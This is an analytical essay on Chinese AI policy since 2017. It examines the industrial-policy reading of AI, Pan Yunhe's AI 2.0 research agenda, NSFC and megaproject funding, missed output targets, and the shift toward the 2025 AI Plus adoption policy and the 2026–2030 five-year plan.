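By 2022 Ding doubted that the usual picture of Chinese industrial policy fitted AI. In *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, Ding (2022) classed AI with electricity as a likely general-purpose technology. Economists define such a technology as one that has much room for improvement, has uses across many industries, and delivers its value only when other technologies change to suit it.

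A government that wants to build up a single sector, such as aircraft, can choose two or three companies, protect their secrets and rely on military orders. Ding argued that these methods suit AI badly. Companies that develop general algorithms do not have the specialised data of every industry that might use their algorithms, so they need to share tools and work with outsiders. He looked in three areas for signs that Chinese policy had adapted.

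Ding's evidence on openness is mixed. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 was the first to endorse open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. In a survey of 1,578 students and researchers in computer vision, more than 70 per cent of those with jobs used PyTorch, a set of tools originally developed by Facebook, and only 6.5 per cent used any Chinese equivalent. Ding took this as evidence that ties across borders are resilient. But the industry ministry was promoting a Chinese alternative to GitHub, the American site where programmers share code. Developers' use of foreign tools does not show that the government has given up its policy of self-sufficiency.

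The "national team" is better evidence for his view. It grew from four companies to 15 by August 2019, when MOST also let other companies apply. The ministry put the online retailer JD.com in charge of smart supply chains, but Alibaba kept competing in that field. This was far from protecting two or three champions, though the state was still choosing companies.

Ding argued that commercial demand had driven Chinese AI and that military support was not essential. He compared this to the American army's coastal forts, which switched from direct to alternating current because civilian industry had already done so. He acknowledged that the Chinese military bought voice recognition, translation and surveillance systems from AI companies. Triolo and Goodrich reported that three military organisations also had seats in the MOST-led office.

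Ding called his findings preliminary and allowed that opposing trends might come to outweigh them. Even if they hold, they still describe a form of industrial policy, though an unusual one, as his title suggests. Laskai had used the same comparison with electricity to argue for a concerted push by the state. Both assumed that a government would try to spread the technology, but they disagreed about which tools it should use.

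### Private interests and public research

A plan can direct research even if it also serves a ministry's ambitions and a province's budget. Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018) came closest to showing how. Sheehan agreed with Creemers that the plan resembled a wish list but thought Creemers had underestimated how much effect a wish list can have. In English translation, the section on strategic goals runs to 530 words and the section on tasks to 6,704. The goals are too abstract to guide a mayor, but the tasks, which include swarm intelligence, brain-inspired chips and smart fisheries, give an ambitious official hundreds of things to subsidise, buy or showcase in the hope of promotion.

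Sheehan expected this to work better for the economy than for science. A city can create demand for face recognition by buying it, but it can't bring about a scientific breakthrough that way. He recalled that deep learning had come from a handful of researchers in a neglected part of the field. An official who chooses freely from a long list may also buy cameras and skip the difficult research.

The other advocates of the industrial reading hardly discuss the research list. Ding described AI 2.0 in 2018 as a comprehensive effort to boost investment in AI education and development, a description that would fit almost any government programme. Zeng wrote about an industry and its subsidies and did not examine the five directions. Their accounts help explain why a ministry wanted a plan and why provinces welcomed it. Unlike Pan's article, they do not explain why the plan includes cross-media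 intelligence, for which MOST had no obvious bureaucratic need.

Triolo and Goodrich found that after the plan came out, agencies adjusted some existing research funds to match its technical goals. MOST set aside more than $100 million in its digital medical equipment programme for devices that use AI, and it sought work on AI theory and algorithms through its robotics programme. A scientist who applied for this money would have had to propose a project on AI, even if a critic could call the change repackaging.

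Local bodies are harder to judge. In 2019 ChinAI covered the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city had helped set up the year before. The academy's dean took credit for a large labelled image dataset, but the paper on it came from the company Megvii, and Ding suspected that the academy's contribution was mostly public relations. He was more impressed by Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, a provincial body with city funding, because it offered researchers time on a very large computing cluster, which they could not easily get for themselves.

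## What the evidence since 2017 shows

### Who steered

In November 2017 MOST gave the academies' scientists an official role, though Laskai had expected the ministry to push them aside. Its incoming minister, Wang Zhigang, announced an advisory committee on AI headed by Pan, and CSET later profiled all 27 members. Pan and 16 others were academicians of the CAE or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They included Chen Chun and Zheng Nanning, whom Pan had thanked in his 2016 article. Five members came from companies.

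Scientists had most of the committee's seats, but there is little sign that they had much power. At the same meeting, MOST launched the office that would carry out the 2017 plan, with representatives from 15 ministries and commissions. CSET found press reports of only one later event that the whole committee attended, the office's work conference in February 2019. Members may well have met privately or given advice individually, but the public record is thin for a body that was supposed to guide a national strategy. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, told a business newspaper that the committee's job was to give professional guidance, particularly on developing China's AI industry.

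Pan seems to have kept his post. Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller, describes him as the committee's current director. However, the agencies leading AI policy have changed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) divides the period since 2017 into four eras, most of them led by different agencies.

| Era | Leading agency | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | MOST | Fast growth with little regulation |
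| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Internet regulator | Control of online content and technology companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Internet regulator and economic planning commission | Recovery from a weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Undecided as of July 2025 | Growth and control at the same time |

MOST, which set up Pan's committee, led only in the first era. Outside experts still had influence later. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required AI developers to guarantee that all their training data was true and accurate. Scholars held roundtables and suggested changes, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was milder. But the experts were trying to persuade officials, who made the final decision.

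The evidence fairly strongly favours the officials on policy as a whole. It favours the scientists on the content of research, at least at the start, because the State Council took its list of research directions from Pan.

### Where the research money went

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main funder of basic research, runs a programme called "Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods", a title that echoes Pan's article. CSET has translated two of the programme's annual guides for applicants. NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) lists the faults of deep learning as poor robustness, poor explainability and a heavy dependence on data, which is close to Pan's complaint of 2016. The foundation's remedy was to combine learning with explicit rules, so that a model needs fewer labelled examples.

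The guides match Pan's diagnosis better than his list of directions. The 2023 topics include new ways for people and computers to interact, and models that combine text, images and video, which is close to cross-media intelligence. Neither guide has a topic on crowds of people solving problems online. Both give a lot of space to AI as a tool for chemists, biologists and physicists, whereas Pan had mostly written about demand from cities, hospitals and factories.

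By 2025 the programme included large language models, systems like the one behind ChatGPT that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) invites work on why such models improve with size and how they reason in steps. It also offers to fund a new kind of general-purpose model that separates memory from reasoning and has at least 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Brain-inspired AI appears in both years.

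The sums are small.

| Type of project | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 25–30 at about RMB 800,000 | about 15 at about RMB 400,000 |
| Key support | 6–8 at about RMB 3 million | about 6 at about RMB 3 million |
| Integration | none | about 3 at RMB 8–12 million |
| Total | RMB 38–48 million | RMB 48–60 million |

The 2025 total is about $7–8 million in direct costs, for projects that last three or four years. In the same year, China disclosed details of an RMB 60 billion state fund for early-stage AI companies, about a thousand times as much (Cao, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*). The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the fund buys shares and may get its money back, while the guide covers one year of a single grant programme. But a fairer comparison would probably not close so wide a gap.

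The megaproject was a larger source of research money. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for Chinese spending in 2018 that they could compare with American federal spending on civilian AI research. They found at least $138 million: $82 million from megaprojects, $32 million from the NSFC and $24 million from another set of national programmes. They thought government guidance funds might have invested up to $6 billion in the same year, but did not consider that money comparable.

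Their figure for megaprojects depends on an American definition of AI. They excluded $49 million of the $131 million they examined, whereas CSET had counted the full $131 million. The American scheme has separate categories for robotics and autonomous systems, human-computer interaction, and large-scale data analysis. Those categories cover much of three of Pan's five directions, so CSET's higher figure is probably the better measure of what AI 2.0 received.

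The programme is still running, now under the name of the 2017 plan. The Shanghai government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) announced one call for proposals, and NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) invited the university's researchers to apply for the next one, in June 2026. A total budget is harder to find. Colvin and colleagues warned that complete data on megaprojects may not be public. They also calculated that the two most transparent funding programmes made up only about 10 per cent of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian research in 2018.

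Pan's research agenda clearly received some money, and was still receiving it nine years after the government adopted the megaproject. Companies received much more state capital. The evidence for that imbalance is good, although nobody can give a reliable ratio.

### Results against the output targets

The 2017 plan set a target of RMB 150 billion for the core AI industry by 2020. Zeng cited a widely used estimate of RMB 57 billion for 2019. The estimates he found for 2020 ranged from RMB 40 billion to RMB 160 billion, and most were far below the target. China therefore probably missed it, but these estimates were forecasts and varied widely.

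Part of the trouble is deciding what counts as an AI company. Zeng also cited a report in which the consultancy Deloitte said that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to obtain subsidies. That figure is too round to take literally. But if even half of those companies were not working on AI, the measured size of the industry depends mainly on whether statisticians accepted their claims to be AI companies. The same problem affects any verdict on the 2025 target of RMB 400 billion.

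Planners seem to have kept the 2017 plan's figure for 2030. According to the Hangzhou government's *15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), China's AI-related industries should exceed RMB 10 trillion during 2026–2030. The industry may be on course, or planners may just not have wanted to revise a well-known number.

It is also hard to say how much of the growth came from the 2017 plan. Singer and Sheehan reported that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. The State Council released the plan in late July 2017, so it can explain only part of that rise. By Zeng's figures, total financing for Chinese AI fell by about 35 per cent in 2019 even though official support continued, so investors were evidently responding to more than that support.

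### How Pan's technical forecast fared

Pan's 60-year forecast for general machine intelligence extends to about 2076, and after ten years it looks very cautious. A single language model can now write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems.

Pan's theory that a new information environment calls for a new AI has held up better, since language models depend on the enormous quantity of text people have put online. But they also depend on the transformer, a crucial design that Google engineers proposed in 2017 and that his list of directions doesn't hint at. Chinese officials did not foresee it either. Singer and Sheehan wrote that officials at the time mostly thought of AI as a set of separate applications, such as face and speech recognition.

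Of the five directions, big-data intelligence and cross-media intelligence have fared best, since the leading models are trained on vast datasets and many of them handle images, sound and video as well as text. These models are still hard to explain, a problem Pan had hoped to fix. Autonomous intelligence has also made progress in driverless vehicles. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, that driverless taxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. Hybrid-augmented intelligence is hard to assess, because almost any use of a chatbot at work might count. Crowd intelligence has the weakest record, because although language models were trained on what online crowds had written, the crowds no longer solve the problems themselves.

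Companies made most of these advances. According to Singer and Sheehan, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind despite years of investment. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that restored official confidence in early 2025, came from a little-known start-up with links to a hedge fund. By 10 March 2026 Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models in one index, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones, but they were popular abroad. In November The Record reported that two US House committee chairs believed American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise.

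Pan's circle adjusted to language models without giving up its older ideas. In June 2023 Yue-Guang Lyu and Pan's Zhejiang colleague Fei Wu introduced a special issue of a CAE journal. In *Toward a More General Empowering Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they granted that language models were more general than earlier AI but objected that these models relied on statistical patterns and sometimes made things up. Pan's contribution to the issue was about crowd intelligence. According to GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025), he suggested in September 2025 that developers could first build specialised large models and then train them together into a general one, just as people become specialists before they become generalists. Pan offered this as an alternative to the usual route of adapting a general model to a particular field.

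Other Chinese scientists doubt that language models can lead to general AI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected their views in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, said China's achievements in language models were like climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Huang Tiejun, the founder of another Beijing institute, wanted to combine language models with brain-inspired AI and with "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or a simulation of it.

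In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a former president of Zhejiang University, called for several routes to general AI, including distributed group intelligence, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous decision-making. These closely resemble three of Pan's five directions for AI 2.0. Language models have largely absorbed the two missing directions, big data and cross-media. The rest of Pan's list seems to have survived as a set of alternatives to language models, the technology that succeeded.

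Hannas and colleagues went further and suggested that China's wider range of research might give it an advantage. Their evidence for the range is good, but they did not measure how Chinese researchers divide their effort. They searched for papers that discuss both general AI and language models, reviewed 63 and picked out 24 that address the models' weaknesses. Several of the 24 aim to make language models work better, for instance by adapting them efficiently to new tasks. Many of the models' critics run institutes devoted to other approaches. Language models have also since become much better at mathematics and reasoning, two of the weaknesses the critics stressed.

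A few months later, three of the same analysts presented Wuhan as the place where China is testing another route. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025) describes a "social simulator" that Zhu's colleagues are building there. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society with millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to try out policies or monitor crowd movements, and its designers hope the AI will become more general by learning from this activity. The simulator had reached version 1.0 by October 2024.

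The Wuhan project exists, but the idea that it will lead to general AI comes from its developers. Hannas and colleagues cited a passage in the NSFC's 2025 guide as confirmation of state backing, but the passage is about simulations "driven by physical principles" and mentions neither Wuhan nor social governance. It is also one of nine topics competing for about six grants, so the foundation may not have funded anything under it. Wuhan's main AI computing centre hosts a large multimodal model with a claimed 100 billion parameters, so even there the alternatives are being developed alongside the mainstream technology.

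### From output to adoption

In August 2025 the State Council published AI Plus, its policy for spreading AI through the economy, government and daily life. The policy sets targets for adoption, rather than for output in yuan as the 2017 plan did. The State Council (2025) wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In a short passage on AI research, it also supports "multi-path technology exploration" and new model designs, which leaves room for the approaches that Zhu and Wu favour without choosing any of them.

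In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan read AI Plus as a plan for using roughly the AI that already exists. He reported that the planning commission wrote it and that it does not present general AI as the force behind the coming changes. He acknowledged that this could be a smokescreen for a hidden programme but thought it more likely that applications really were the Party's priority. He expected the policy to work like the 2017 plan, as a signal to which officials and companies would respond with their own projects.

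Sheehan doubted that local governments would respond as eagerly this time, because they are short of money and fitting AI into a factory is much harder than putting a restaurant on a delivery app. According to the figures he used, investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. He also could not establish whether the 70 and 90 per cent targets applied to the whole economy or only to six priority areas, and the Chinese specialists he asked disagreed. Since nobody can measure progress towards them, the targets are mainly a way to get officials to act.

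His Carnegie colleague Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, was blunter and predicted that the plan would fall short. He noted that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade. He argued that fitting AI to a hospital's work takes months or years of development, and that few investors were willing to wait. Funding has improved since then. In the DigiChina collection of March 2026, Triolo described banks expanding their loans to technology firms and a run of stock-market listings by Chinese chip and AI companies. This weakens Singer's argument about funding, but not his point about how long hospitals need to develop AI that fits their work.

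In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding distinguished a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions, and argued that spreading them matters more for a general-purpose technology. He thought China looked weaker by that standard than when judged by its laboratories. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share. China also had fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and fewer papers co-written by university and company researchers.

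Sheehan disagreed with Ding. He thought China had spread new technology very successfully for 20 years, from factory upgrades to mobile payments. Both have a point, since Ding treated mobile payments as an exception and most of his evidence concerned businesses. More recent figures support Ding on cloud computing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, put cloud use at about 28 per cent in China and about 60 per cent in America. Her measure may differ from Ding's, but the gap is similar.

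Contributors to the same collection saw AI at the centre of the five-year plan for 2026–2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist, counted 52 mentions of it, up from six in the previous plan. Caixin's commentary nevertheless called the government's tone "remarkably subdued". The two observations are compatible, because officials can mention a technology often and still promise little. They promised very little on general AI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the collection, found only a modest line about exploring paths towards it, and no mention of it in the government's annual work report. This counts against Johnson's claim that general AI is a top priority of the Party, though not against the weaker view that the state wants to keep the option open.

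The evidence that policy has shifted towards adoption is therefore strong, but China has not moved away from industrial policy. Charles Sun of Yale reported that the finance ministry had proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that energy subsidies had cut power costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese chips. CSET's Ben Murphy noticed that the new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes, even on state-funded projects. This is a response to companies often failing to use Chinese discoveries, which come largely from state universities and institutes.
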